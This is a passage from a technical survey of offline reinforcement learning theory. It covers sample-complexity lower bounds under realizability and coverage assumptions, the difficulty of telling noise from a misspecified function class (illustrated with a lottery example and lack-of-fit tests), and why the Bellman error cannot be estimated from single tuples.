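They could not prove it, and they showed that two natural approaches would fail. The first uses an exponentially large family of environments, as many lower bounds in learning theory do. A learner that knows the family can treat it as a class of models, and the number of samples it needs then grows only with the logarithm of the family's size. The second uses an environment with few states but hides which state is which. A learner can then merge all states that have the same values under every candidate function. Under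 realizability, these states also have the same Q* values, so the learner can still find Q*.

Xie and Jiang (2021), in *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability*, then gave an algorithm that needs no assumption about the class beyond realizability. The algorithm, Batch Value-Function Tournament (BVFT), compares the candidates in pairs. For a pair f and f′, it rounds the values of both functions and groups together state-action pairs that have the same rounded value under f and the same rounded value under f′. With 100 possible rounded values, there are at most 10,000 groups, regardless of the number of states. The functions that are constant on each group form a new class. If f or f′ is Q*, this class contains Q* up to rounding.

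Fitting a class of this kind by least squares just averages the targets in each group. An average cannot exceed the largest target, so the estimates cannot grow as they did in the two-state example, and Q* is the only function the fitted update leaves unchanged. BVFT therefore measures how far f is from its fitted update in each pairing and scores f by its worst result. Q* gets a good result in every pairing, while a candidate far from Q* gets a bad one at least when paired with Q*. Pairings without Q* can give misleading results, but these cannot affect the score of Q* or hide a candidate's bad result.

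The number of comparisons BVFT makes grows with the square of the number of candidate functions. A class of a million functions requires about 10^12 comparisons, so BVFT is better suited to choosing among a few already trained networks.

BVFT did not refute the conjecture, because it relies on a stricter form of coverage. Every action must make up a minimum share of the data in each state, and the probability of any transition to a state s′ must be at most a constant times the share of s′ in the data. Suppose a start state leads at random to one of 1,000 states, each of which always leads to its own successor. If the data are spread evenly over the three stages, the usual coefficient is only 3. Under the stricter definition it is 3,000, because each successor follows its predecessor with probability 1 but makes up only 1/3,000 of the data.

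### The lower bound that settled the conjecture

Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved Chen and Jiang's conjecture in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* (2021). They constructed a family of environments with S states, two actions and C of at most 16. A class of two functions contains the value function of every policy in every one of these environments, yet any algorithm needs on the order of S^(1/3) samples to find a near-optimal policy. Since S can be arbitrarily large, no sample bound can depend only on C, |F| and the horizon.

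In each environment, the only decision that matters is between a safe option with a known payoff and a gamble. There are many intermediate states, some of them "planted", and the gamble always leads to a planted one. A planted state leads to a final state X with probability α and otherwise to a final state Y. An unplanted state leads to a final state Z with probability β and otherwise to Y. The agent stays in the final state forever and receives a reward of 1 per step in X, 0 in Y and α/β in Z. The environments come in two kinds.

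| | First kind | Second kind |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states that are planted | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| α, the chance of X from a planted state | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| β, the chance of Z from an unplanted state | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Reward per step in Z | 1/3 | 1 |
| Share of all intermediate states that lead to X, Y, Z | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 |
| Better choice at the start | safe option | gamble |

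The safe option has the same value as a gamble with α = 3/8. With γ = 0.9, the wrong choice lowers the return by about 1.0, where the best possible return is 3.0 or 4.1.

The data include all the intermediate states equally often, together with the start and every final state except Z. The learner cannot decide because, as the last two rows of the table show, the outcomes from the intermediate states have the same frequencies in both kinds, and the data never include the reward in Z. To estimate α, the learner would have to know which intermediate states are planted. For that, it would need to see the same intermediate state more than once, for example as the result of a gamble in one tuple and as the starting point of another. With a huge number of states this hardly ever happens, as with the two separate lists of tuples in off-policy evaluation. A class that distinguished good states from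 bad ones solved the problem in that case, but neither function in the class here separates planted from unplanted states, because the reward in Z makes them equally valuable.

No policy can reach the unplanted states, so the learner would be better off without data from them. If the data contained only planted states, the learner could infer α directly from the fraction of transitions to X. Foster and colleagues call this problem over-coverage. Concentrability does not rule it out, because it only requires enough data where policies can go. It also allows the data to omit Z. Xie and Jiang's stricter condition would require the data to include Z, because unplanted states lead there, and the learner could then identify the kind of environment from a single observation of Z's reward.

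The two-function class is not complete either. In an environment of the first kind, the Bellman update of the value function for the second kind is three times as large on unplanted states as on planted ones, and neither function in the class has this form. A class containing the right update for every set of planted states would need exponentially many members, so ln|F| would grow in proportion to the number of states.

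Foster and colleagues prove a second result for data collected by running policies in the environment, which excludes states that no policy can reach. The number of samples must still grow either with a power of the number of states or exponentially with C or the horizon. However, the constructions in both results require random transitions. In deterministic environments, realizability and a small C are enough, because the learner can find Q* by minimizing the Bellman error.

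### Complete trajectories and linear value functions

Later work looked for additional conditions that would make learning possible. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL* (Tkachuk, Weisz and Szepesvári, 2024) keeps concentrability but assumes that the data consist of complete trajectories from a single policy. It also assumes that the value function of every memoryless policy, whose actions depend only on the current state, is linear in d known features. Under these conditions, the number of trajectories needed to find a near-optimal policy is polynomial in d, C, the number of steps H and 1/ε, and independent of the number of states.

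Even if every policy's value function is linear in the features, Bellman completeness can fail. The proof handles this by having the learner skip states where the choice of action hardly matters under any policy. The Bellman update of any function is then approximately linear in the features, so completeness holds approximately. But the learner now needs to know the total reward collected along the way and the state where the agent ended up, which it can get from complete trajectories but not from separate tuples.

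*Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan, 2026) proves a similar result for estimating how good a given policy is, provided the learner also knows the policy that produced the data. It also improves the earlier bound for finding a good policy to C³H⁷d³/ε² trajectories, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This bound does not depend on the number of states, but it does not guarantee that a realistic dataset would be large enough. When C, H and d are all 10 and ε = 1, it is 10^13 trajectories, before the omitted factors.

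All the conditions seem to matter. If the data are trajectories but only the evaluated policy's value function is linear, the exponential lower bound of Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues applies. Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan also list learning as impossible when the class contains the value functions of all policies but is not linear. Che identifies a case that was still open in 2025, in which the class contains the value functions of all policies and the data come from running a policy but cover only one good policy well. He suspects that these conditions are sufficient.

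### When the data cover only the best policy

Covering every policy is a lot to ask of a fixed dataset. Many practical methods hope that it is enough for the data to cover the best one. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, show that in this case even completeness is not enough. Their class has only four functions and is both realizable and complete, and the data cover the best policy to within a constant factor. The learner still needs on the order of

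min(√|S|, 1/Δ²) / ε

tuples, where |S| is the number of states and Δ is the smallest gap in any state between the values of the best and second-best actions. With 10^12 states, Δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.1, this is about ten million tuples for a choice among four functions.

In their construction, the agent first chooses between two actions. One gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2 and leads through a large group of states to a state s_A. The other gives 1 with probability 1/2 + Δ and leads through another large group to a state s_B. In both s_A and s_B, the data contain only an action z, which gives 1 in s_B and 0 in s_A. In s_A, one of two untried actions gives 1 and the other gives −2, but the data don't show which is which. Because the best action in s_A also gives 1, Q* assigns the same value to all the states in both groups. The class therefore does not help the learner find out which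 first action leads where. The learner must either detect the difference of Δ in the first reward, which takes about 1/Δ² samples, or wait until the same state appears in two tuples, which takes about √|S|.

Here, confusing two actions whose values differ by Δ loses about 1 instead of the usual Δ, because the second-best first action is nearly as good only if the agent then picks the right untried action. If the agent doesn't know which action that is, the safest choice is z, which gives no reward in s_A. Liu and colleagues conclude that estimating Q* well and choosing a safe policy are separate problems. They illustrate this with two candidates for Q*. One assigns actions x and y values of 1 and 0, the other assigns them 0 and 1, and both assign a third action 0.99. A learner that follows one candidate may lose 1, while taking the third action loses only 0.01 whichever candidate is correct.

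They also give conditions under which partial coverage is enough. For example, a complete class suffices if the best action is clearly better than the alternatives in every state, or if the objective includes a suitable penalty for deviating from a reference policy. With such a penalty, the number of samples grows as 1/ε².

The table below compares the results for finding a good policy. The sample counts omit constants and logarithms, except the logarithm of the class size. In the first two rows, ε is a fraction of the largest possible return.

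| Result | What the class contains | Coverage and data | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Jiang | Q* and all updates | all policies, tuples | C·ln\|F\| / (ε²(1 − γ)^4) are enough |
| Xie and Jiang | Q* | every transition, tuples | C²·ln\|F\| / (ε⁴(1 − γ)^8) are enough |
| Foster and colleagues | Q^π for every policy | all policies, tuples | at least S^(1/3) needed |
| Tkachuk and colleagues, 2026 | Q^π for every policy, linear in d features | all policies, trajectories | C³H⁷d³/ε² are enough |
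| Liu and colleagues | Q* and all updates | best policy only, tuples | at least min(√\|S\|, 1/Δ²)/ε needed |

### Enough samples but too much computation

A learner may have enough information to find a good policy but be unable to compute it in reasonable time. Karimi and Tan (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability*, study an assumption between realizability for Q* alone and realizability for every policy. They assume that the value function of every policy in a given set is linear in known features, and the learner has to do nearly as well as the best policy in that set. The learner has a generative model, so coverage is not an issue.

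Karimi and Tan consider the set of policies that choose the action with the highest score, where the score is a weighted sum of a second set of features. Finding a policy within 0.05 of the best in this set is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in time polynomial in the numbers of features and steps unless P = NP, which most computer scientists consider unlikely. The proof turns each logical formula into an environment where a good policy would solve a hard problem about the formula. For policies that choose actions at random with probabilities based on such scores, they derive a nearly exponential lower bound on computing time from a stronger assumption about the difficulty of these formulas. By contrast, if the value functions of all policies are linear, efficient algorithms exist for learners with a generative model.

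### Larger datasets and networks

The lower bounds concern specially constructed environments, and large networks with plenty of data may avoid these difficulties in practice. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested how much performance improves with more data and larger networks on four difficult simulated robot tasks, including moving cubes, solving a button puzzle and steering a humanoid through a maze. They generated datasets of up to one billion transitions, 1,000 times the usual size. To rule out other causes of failure, they gave the learners the state directly instead of images and removed goals that might require generalizing beyond the data. They also checked that the same methods could solve versions of the tasks with fewer objects when trained on data from the same scripted policies.

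None of the four methods solved all four tasks, even with a billion transitions, and all of them failed completely on the hardest cube task. The researchers also enlarged one method's network to as many as 591 million parameters, up to 35 times its original size, which improved performance on some tasks but was not enough to master them. One of the four methods imitates the recorded behavior without estimating values, so errors in value functions cannot fully explain the failures. Park and colleagues argue that long tasks make both value functions and policies hard to learn.

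A simpler experiment isolates the effect on value functions. The agent must pass through 256 to 4,096 states in order, and a wrong action sends it back to the start. Park and colleagues compared ordinary DQN, whose targets use the estimate one step ahead, with a version whose targets sum 64 recorded rewards and add the estimate 64 steps ahead. With 4,096 states, information about the goal has to pass through about 4,096 successive targets in ordinary DQN and 64 in the other version. Both versions must represent the same optimal value function, so realizability cannot explain a difference between them. Ordinary DQN's performance fell faster as the number of states grew.

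Park and colleagues attribute this to errors in the targets that accumulate over successive steps. That fits the theory, in which the difficulty comes from fitting a function to the learner's own estimates, but the comparison does not show how much of the error arises because the network's class is not complete. On the robot tasks, using targets computed over several steps also made additional data much more useful, even with networks of the original size. These targets require recorded sequences instead of separate tuples, as does the method of Tkachuk, Weisz and Szepesvári.

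## Why samples cannot tell noise from a wrong function class

Realizability is hard to check against data, partly because it is a claim about every state and a sample contains only some of them. Suppose a locked door separates cells 9 and 10 of the corridor. Every cell from 10 on is then worth 0, so the class c × 0.9^k no longer contains the true value function. Walks that start in cells 0, 1 and 2 never reach the door, so their returns are the same with or without it.

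The modeller can avoid this obstacle by requiring the class to be nearly right on average, over the distribution of states that produced the data, rather than right everywhere. Although random samples are usually good at estimating averages, Jiang proved that a sample can fail to show whether even this weaker condition holds when every state is equally likely to appear in it.

### Two lotteries with the same records

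Suppose a lottery website gives each visitor a random 12-digit code, and each play of a code pays either 1 or 0. The code is the state, playing it is the only action, and the episode then ends. The function class contains a single function, which assigns a value of 1/2 to all 10^12 codes. The website could work in two ways:

- In the coin-flip world, the server flips a fair coin at every play. Each code is worth 1/2, so the class is realizable.
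- In the fixed-label world, the operator flipped a coin once for each code before the website opened, and the server looks up the result. Each code is worth exactly 0 or exactly 1. The class is off by 1/2 at every code, so its mean squared error is 1/4.

The difference would matter to a visitor who could choose a code, because half the codes always win in the fixed-label world, while no code is better than another in the coin-flip world.

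Jiang's Proposition 10 uses this construction without the lottery. It states that there are a finite class and a constant ε such that, for any sample size n and any δ > 0, there is a distribution for which no algorithm can determine with probability 1/2 + δ or more whether the class is realizable up to an error of ε. Here ε can be any number below 1/4, because the class is either exactly right or wrong by 1/4.

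For the proof, suppose a fair coin decides which of the two worlds the learner is in, so guessing succeeds half the time. The learner receives n codes with their results and has to identify which world it is in. We can generate the sample in two steps, drawing all the codes and then all the results. The codes are uniformly random in both worlds, so they carry no information about the world.

Now suppose that all n codes are different. The results are then n independent fair coin flips in both worlds, because the operator in the fixed-label world made a separate flip for each code. With three different codes, for example, the results 1, 0, 1 have a probability of 1/8 in both worlds. The sample doesn't show when the flips happened. Any test therefore gives each answer with the same probability in both worlds, so it is right exactly half the time.

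A test can do better only if some code appears twice. Even if it were always right in that case, its probability of success would be at most

1/2 + (probability of a repeat)/2.

For a fixed n, the probability of a repeat falls towards zero as the number of codes grows. With enough codes, the test's advantage is therefore below δ, which completes the proof.

With 10,000 plays there are about 50 million pairs of plays, and each pair has a 1 in 10^12 chance of sharing a code. The probability of a repeat is therefore about 5 in 100,000, so no test beats guessing by more than about 0.000025. The best test is to conclude "coin flips" if some code has two different results, and "fixed labels" otherwise. Its advantage is about half that bound, because two coin flips for the same code agree half the time.

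| Plays | Expected pairs with the same code | Chance of any repeat | Success of the best test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 0.005% | 50.001% |
| 100,000 | 0.005 | 0.5% | 50.1% |
| 1 million | 0.5 | 39% | 61% |
| 2 million | 2 | 86% | 82% |
| 3 million | 4.5 | 99% | 95% |
| 5 million | 12.5 | over 99.99% | 99.9% |

Repeated codes become likely at around a million plays, which is the square root of the number of codes, because the number of pairs of plays grows with the square of the number of plays. After a million plays, at least 99.9999% of the codes are still unseen.

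### Noise and misfit add up

The two worlds look alike because the learner can only compare its function with noisy results, not with true values. The expected squared difference between a function and a result is the variance of the noise plus the squared difference between the function and the true value. In the coin-flip world this sum is 1/4 + 0, and in the fixed-label world it is 0 + 1/4. From a sample without repeats, the learner can estimate the sum well but cannot separate the two terms. Jiang traces the problem to the definition of Q* as an average over everything that can follow a particular state and action. Without further assumptions, estimating such an average requires observing that state more than once.

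Larger classes have the same problem as a class with a single constant function. Let f be any candidate with values between 0.1 and 0.9, and suppose each code x wins with probability f(x). The server either draws the result afresh at each play or draws it once and keeps it. Samples in which no code repeats again have the same distribution in both cases. If the server draws afresh, f is exactly right. If the results are fixed, the mean squared error of f is about 0.09 or more. Adding a million other candidates would not help, because the chance that any of them fits 10^12 random labels noticeably better is negligible.

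The argument requires the noise level to be unknown. If the modeller knew that the server never flips coins, they could attribute the whole error of 1/4 to misfit. In the corridor, we could likewise rule out straight lines because the returns had no noise.

The square root in the lottery example also appears in regression more generally. Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, study confidence intervals for the average label at a new input, without assuming anything about how this average depends on the input. Let n be the number of observations and M the number of inputs, all about equally common. If M is far above n², almost no input repeats, and the intervals cannot shrink towards zero length. If M is far below n², they can, and the shortest possible length is proportional to M^(1/4)/n^(1/2). With 10^12 inputs, and ignoring constants, 100 million observations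 give a length of 0.1, although 99.99% of the inputs remain unseen. This works because the inputs that repeat are a random sample of all inputs. Knowing the distribution of the inputs does not improve the result, just as knowing that all codes are equally likely does not help in the lottery.

Smaller misfits are harder to detect. Suppose each code has a fixed winning probability of either 0.4 or 0.6, chosen at random, so the class is off by only 0.1. A bound in Lee and Barber's proof implies that a test needs at least 45 million plays to distinguish this world from the coin-flip world with 95% reliability.

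### Observing the same state again

The proof depends on no code being repeated, so it does not apply to a learner that can choose to repeat codes. A visitor who can choose codes learns more about which world they are in by playing ten codes twice each than by making three million random plays. All ten pairs agree in the fixed-label world, but the probability of this in the coin-flip world is 1 in 1,024.

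A second independent observation at exactly the same input is called a replicate. Statisticians use replicates in the lack-of-fit test, which NIST's *How can I test whether any significant terms are missing or misspecified* describes step by step. Suppose there are n observations at u different inputs, and the modeller has fitted a function with p free parameters. The test computes two quantities:

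pure error = the sum of (observation − average at its input)², divided by n − u

lack of fit = the sum over inputs of (number of observations there) × (average − fitted value)², divided by u − p

The pure error does not depend on the fitted function, so it estimates the variance of the noise even if that function is wrong. The lack of fit estimates the same variance only if the function has the right form, and otherwise tends to be larger. The test rejects the function if the ratio of lack of fit to pure error is too large to be plausible by chance. If the noise is normally distributed and the function has the right form, this ratio follows the F distribution. NIST gives 5% as the most common risk of rejecting a correct form.

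In the corridor, suppose the returns from cells 0, 1 and 2 have noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the modeller wants to test whether the values lie on a straight line. The relevant quantity is the curvature, meaning the value at cell 0, minus twice the value at cell 1, plus the value at cell 2. It is zero for any straight line, while for the true values it is

1 − 1.8 + 0.81 = 0.01.

With m observations at each cell, the estimated curvature has a standard error of 0.05 × √(6/m). For ten observations this is 0.039, about four times the true curvature. The true curvature reaches two standard errors only when m is 600. If the averages at the three cells equal the true values at that sample size, the lack of fit is 0.01 and the pure error is about 0.0025. Their ratio is 4, just above the 5% cutoff of about 3.85. But the averages vary from sample to sample, so the test would reject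 the straight line only about half the time. Rejecting it 90% of the time takes about 1,600 observations per cell.

The number of observations needed depends heavily on the choice of cells. At cells 0, 5 and 10 the curvature is 0.168, and three observations per cell are enough for it to reach two standard errors. With replicates at only two cells, no number of observations would be enough, because a straight line can pass through any two averages. The divisor u − p is then zero, so the test statistic is undefined.

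A function can pass the test and still be wrong. With ten observations at each of cells 0, 1 and 2, the straight line would pass more than nine times out of ten. Repeated observations at these cells also provide no information about a locked door at cell 10.

*Pure error* is a reliable measure of noise because it treats every input as a separate category. According to *MOODE* (2024), which describes a software package for designing experiments, the estimate requires only that the effects of the treatment and the experimental unit are additive, and it does not depend on which function the modeller uses to approximate the relationship. *Pure Error REML for Analyzing Data from Multi-Stratum Designs* (Gilmour and Goos, 2025) notes that statisticians have recommended replicates since the beginnings of response surface methodology, which fits a surface to measured experimental outcomes. But a widely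 used method for experiments with several levels of randomization gives no pure-error estimate. Gilmour and Goos obtain one by treating each combination of settings as a separate treatment.

### Simulators and records

In reinforcement learning, a learner gets replicates by resetting to the same state, which a generative model or a local simulator allows. If it resets to a state 600 times and follows the same policy each time, it gets 600 independent returns from that state. Jiang's proof does not apply to such a learner, because the learner can see whether results from the same state differ. He adds that resetting is probably available only in simulated environments.

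A log of real experience usually contains few exact repeats, and the modeller cannot produce more on demand. How soon repeats appear depends on the number of common states rather than the number of possible ones, and Lee and Barber define their M to reflect this. A medical record with 40 yes-or-no entries has about 10^12 possible forms, but if nearly all patients have one of 10,000 equally common forms, a repeat is likely after about 120 patients. The modeller can then test whether a function of the record gives the right average outcome for each form. However, two patients with the same record may differ in ways that affect the outcome, and these differences count as noise in the test.

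Whether two runs count as repeats also depends on what the state includes. The simplest way to reset a simulator is to save a copy of the computer's memory and restore it later. This copy may include the pseudorandom number generator that produces the simulator's coin flips. If it does, every restored run gives the same result, even in the coin-flip world, and the learner would mistake random labels for fixed ones.

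If the state includes the generator, each state has a value of exactly 0 or 1, so the class that assigns 1/2 to every state is wrong. If the state is only the code that the agent sees, each state has value 1/2 and the class is right. To test the class for an agent that sees only the code, the modeller has to restore the code but give the generator a new starting point.

Jiang makes the same point with the earlier example, in which two states are worth 1 and 0 and the class assigns 0.5 to both. The learner cannot distinguish this case from a single state with a coin-flip reward. He argues that realizability therefore depends on where the modeller draws the boundary between agent and environment, although moving it changes neither the data nor how the algorithm uses them.

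### Structure that links the inputs

It may be reasonable to dismiss the fixed-label world as contrived, because few real environments assign values to their states by coin flips. But doing so assumes that values at different states are related, and a sample in which no state repeats does not justify that assumption. If the assumption is true, tests can tell noise from a wrong function class even without repeated states.

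Aubin and Leoni-Aubin (2010), in *A Simple Lack-of-Fit Test for Regression Models*, test a fully specified function of a single variable. They sort the observations by that variable and find the longest run that lies entirely above or entirely below the function. If the function is right and the noise is equally likely to be positive or negative, each observation falls above or below it like a coin flip. In 1,000 observations, a run of 20 or more then has a probability of only about 1 in 1,000. A long run therefore suggests that the function is too low or too high over a whole stretch of inputs. The test would find nothing unusual in the fixed-label world, because neighboring codes have unrelated labels. Devroye, Györfi and colleagues, in *A nearest neighbor estimate of the residual variance*, estimate the noise by treating nearby inputs as near-replicates, which fails in that world for the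 same reason.

Linear structure can help even when inputs are far apart. *Estimating Learnability in the Sublinear Data Regime* (2018) shows that when each input consists of d numbers, on the order of √d observations can be enough to estimate how much of the labels' variance the best linear function explains. Approximating that function takes on the order of d observations. For d = 10^6, ignoring constants, the estimate takes about a thousand observations and the approximation about a million.

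The simplest case shows how this is possible. Suppose the d numbers in each input are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and the label is a weighted sum of them plus noise with mean 0. For any two observations, multiplying the dot product of the inputs by both labels gives an estimate whose expected value is the sum of the squared weights, which is the variance that the linear function explains. One pair gives a very noisy estimate, but n observations provide about n²/2 pairs. As in the lottery, the square root appears because the information comes from comparing pairs, but here every pair contributes, not just pairs with identical inputs.

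If a linear function explains part of the variance, a class that contains only constants must be wrong. If it explains none, that class may still be wrong, because the true function could be nonlinear. To conclude that the remaining variance is all noise, the modeller has to assume that the true function is linear, and so checks a small class by assuming that a larger one is realizable.

### When the world is fixed first

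Proposition 10 lets the number of inputs depend on the sample size. If the learner increases its sample from 10^4 to 10^7, the probability of a repeat stays at 5 in 100,000 when the number of codes increases from 10^12 to 10^18. If the number of codes stays at 10^12, the learner can tell noise from a wrong function class with a few million plays. It doesn't need to know the number of codes to recognize when it has useful evidence, because it can see whether its sample contains repeats.

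When inputs are continuous, such as a robot's position, the probability of seeing the same input twice is zero. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, studies confidence intervals for the probability that a label is 1, and requires them to be valid for every possible distribution. Suppose this probability is 0.5 at every input. Her lower bound implies that a 90% interval must have an average length of at least 0.9, regardless of the sample size. A method that ignores the data can match this bound by reporting the whole range from 0 to 1 nine times out of ten and an empty interval otherwise.

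The result changes if we fix the distribution first and then let the sample grow without limit. The noise floor, the lowest mean squared error that any function can achieve, is 1/4 in the coin-flip world and 0 in the fixed-label world. *Strong universal consistent estimate of the minimum mean squared error* (Devroye, Ferrario and colleagues, 2013) gives an estimate of the noise floor that, for labels between 0 and 1, converges to the right value with probability 1 under any fixed distribution. The learner could then compare this estimate with the error of the best function in its class.

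But the learner does not know how long this will take. Devroye, Schäfer and colleagues (2003), in *The estimation problem of minimum mean squared error*, report that no estimate of the noise floor converges quickly for all distributions. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) describe a similar result for classifiers. For any learning method and any sequence of positive numbers that tends to zero, however slowly, some fixed distribution keeps the method's excess error above that sequence at infinitely many sample sizes, unless the method is already no better than guessing. A modeller with 10,000 observations therefore cannot use a guarantee of eventual success to judge whether her estimate is already close.

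### What held-out error measures

Modellers usually judge a fitted function by its held-out error, its average squared error on data not used for fitting. If these data contain returns, this error estimates the sum of noise and misfit.

Held-out error is the sum of the noise and the average squared misfit, so a low error limits the misfit. If the error is 0.0025, the average squared misfit is at most about 0.0025, apart from sampling error. However, a function that is right on 99% of the data and off by 0.5 on the other 1% also has an average squared misfit of 0.0025. If a policy visits only the states in that 1%, the function is off by 0.5 in every state the policy visits.

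Held-out data also usually come from the same source as the training data, so they leave out the same states. In the corridor with noisy returns from cells 0, 1 and 2, the true value function has an expected held-out error of 0.0025. The best straight line for those cells has an expected error of 0.002506, even though it is badly wrong at cell 20.

A high held-out error may come entirely from noise. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) points out that even knowing the true function would not reduce the expected squared error below the variance of the noise. Lee and Barber contrast this with prediction intervals, which are meant to contain the next label instead of the true average. We can always check how often such intervals succeed on a held-out sample, because it contains the labels.

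A common response to a high error is to try a larger class. If the error falls from 0.25 to 0.20, the noise floor is at most 0.20, so at least 0.05 of the original error was misfit. If the error does not fall, the modeller learns much less. In the fixed-label world, any function she fits to 10,000 plays has an expected squared error of at least 0.25 on codes she has not seen, as in the coin-flip world. She could try a thousand larger classes without improvement and conclude that the results are pure noise, even though every result was fixed in advance.

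## When the learner never observes the value it is fitting

The tests in the previous section used observed rewards or returns as labels. For many value functions, the data contain no such labels, so the learner must compare its candidates with something else.

### What can serve as a label

If the target is the value function of the policy that generated the data, the observed returns are unbiased labels and the problem is ordinary regression. The learner still cannot separate noise from misfit, but noise adds the same expected amount to every candidate's error, so the learner can rank the candidates. If one candidate has a held-out mean squared error of 0.30 and another has 0.27, the second is closer to the true value function by 0.03 in mean squared distance, apart from sampling error.

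Returns are labels for Q* only if the best policy produced them. If the recorded walks through the corridor were random, the average return from cell 3 would be well below 0.729, however many walks there were. The same problem arises when estimating the value of any policy other than the one that produced the data. Importance sampling can correct for the difference between two policies when trajectories are short, but using it to estimate Q* would require having the best policy already. Learners therefore usually use the Bellman error, which seems to require only single tuples.

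When the goal is to learn what a person wants, the data contain only the person's choices, not even the rewards. In place of labels, the learner has to rely on an assumption about how the person chooses.

### The variance in a squared Bellman error

Only Q* has a Bellman error of zero everywhere, so it seems natural to test a candidate f by averaging its squared Bellman error over the data. For a tuple (s, a, r, s′), let

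y = r + γ · (the largest f(s′, a′) over all actions a′).

The Bellman error is f(s, a) minus the expected value of y, but a tuple provides only one sample of y. The difference that the learner can compute has two parts:

f(s, a) − y = [f(s, a) − E(y)] + [E(y) − y].

The second part has mean zero, so the cross term disappears when we square both sides and take the expected value:

E[(f(s, a) − y)²] = (Bellman error)² + variance of y.

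This is the same sum of misfit and noise as in regression, except that y includes the candidate's own values at the next state, so the amount of noise varies between candidates. A learner that minimizes the sum will favor candidates that assign similar values to all the possible next states, even if those states are not equally good.

For example, suppose a start state leads with equal probability to a winning state, which gives a reward of 1, or a losing state, which gives a reward of 0, and the episode then ends. Without discounting, the true values of the start, winning and losing states are 0.5, 1 and 0. Half of the tuples come from the start state and a quarter from each of the others.

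| Candidate's values (start, winning, losing) | Mean squared Bellman error | Mean squared one-sample error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 1, 0 (the truth) | 0 | 0.125 |
| 0.5, 0.75, 0.25 | 0.031 | 0.0625 |

The second candidate has the lowest one-sample error of all possible functions, so a learner that minimizes this error will choose it even with unlimited data and a class that contains every function. The candidate's values are somewhat less accurate in the winning and losing states, which reduces the variance at the start.

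### A second draw from the same state

In 1995 Leemon Baird proposed a remedy called double sampling. The learner draws two independent outcomes of the same action in the same state, computes f(s, a) − y for each, and multiplies the two differences instead of squaring one. Because the draws are independent, the expected product is the product of the expected differences, which is the squared Bellman error. The second draw needs its own reward as well as its own next state. Otherwise, as Jiang notes, the variance of the reward remains in the estimate.

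In the example, the true value function gives a difference of 0.5 or −0.5 at the start state. The product of two independent differences is 0.25 or −0.25 with equal probability, so its average is zero, as it should be.

The second draw must come from the same state as the first, and a log of real experience in a large state space contains hardly any such repeats. *A Generalized Projected Bellman Error* (2021) gives this as the reason the Bellman error was difficult to minimize without a simulator. According to *An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning* (2015), Baird's method also often learns slowly in practice.

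Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) found in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* that even a correctly measured Bellman error is only weakly related to the distance from the true value function, because errors on the two sides of the Bellman equation can cancel. In a process that never ends, with γ = 0.99, a candidate value function that is too high by 1 in every state has a Bellman error of only 0.01. A candidate that alternates between too high and too low by 0.1 from one step to the next has a Bellman error of 0.199, although its errors in value are a tenth the size.

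### Two processes with the same data

If the learner cannot get a second draw, it might hope that unlimited data of the ordinary kind would eventually reveal the Bellman error. A counterexample from Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, rules this out. It consists of two processes without any choice of action:

- The first process has two states. State A pays 0 and leads to B. State B either pays 1 and leads to A, or pays −1 and leads back to B, with equal probability.
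- The second process has three states, A, B1 and B2, but B1 and B2 look the same to the learner, which sees both as B. State A pays 0 and leads to B1 or B2 with equal probability. B1 always pays 1 and leads to A. B2 always pays −1 and leads to B1 or B2 with equal probability.

In both processes, the learner sees a reward of 0 after every A. After every B, it sees either a reward of 1 followed by A or a reward of −1 followed by another B, each with probability 1/2 and independently of what came before. The two processes therefore produce the same data with the same probabilities, however long the learner watches.

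A candidate value function that assigns 0 to every state has zero Bellman error in the first process, because the expected reward in B is zero, so it is the true value function there. In the second process, its Bellman error is 0 in A, −1 in B1 and 1 in B2. The process spends a third of its time in each state, so the mean squared Bellman error is 2/3. Both processes generate the same distribution of data, so the mean squared Bellman error cannot be calculated from the data alone.

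The learner doesn't need the exact error if it can still find the candidate that minimizes it, but that candidate also differs between the processes. The results below use γ = 0.9.

| Values assigned to A and B | Mean squared Bellman error, first process | Mean squared Bellman error, second process |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| −0.33 and 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.52 |

The first row has the smallest possible error in the first process, and the second row has the smallest in the second, among candidates that treat B1 and B2 alike. A learner that fits observed returns by least squares arrives at 0 and 0 in both processes, because the average return after A and after B is zero in each. Returns therefore determine which candidate is best, though not how far it is from the truth, while the Bellman error does not even determine the best candidate.

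Some algorithms instead minimize the projected Bellman error, which is the size of the function in the class nearest to the Bellman error. As Hanna points out in lecture slides, the data distribution determines this quantity, so it is learnable. However, the projection removes the part of the error that would show that the class is wrong. In the second process, the errors of −1 in B1 and 1 in B2 average to zero, so the zero function has no projected error, even though two thirds of the time its value is wrong by 1.

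### Where the agent ends and the environment begins

The second process differs from the first only in a distinction that the learner cannot see. Whether such a distinction is part of the state depends on where the modeller draws Jiang's boundary between agent and environment. For example, a program that learns to play an Atari game usually shrinks each screen image before passing it to a neural network. The states are the full-resolution screens if the modeller treats the shrinking as part of the agent, and the smaller images if it is treated as part of the environment. The program does the same computation either way, but Q* is generally a different function.

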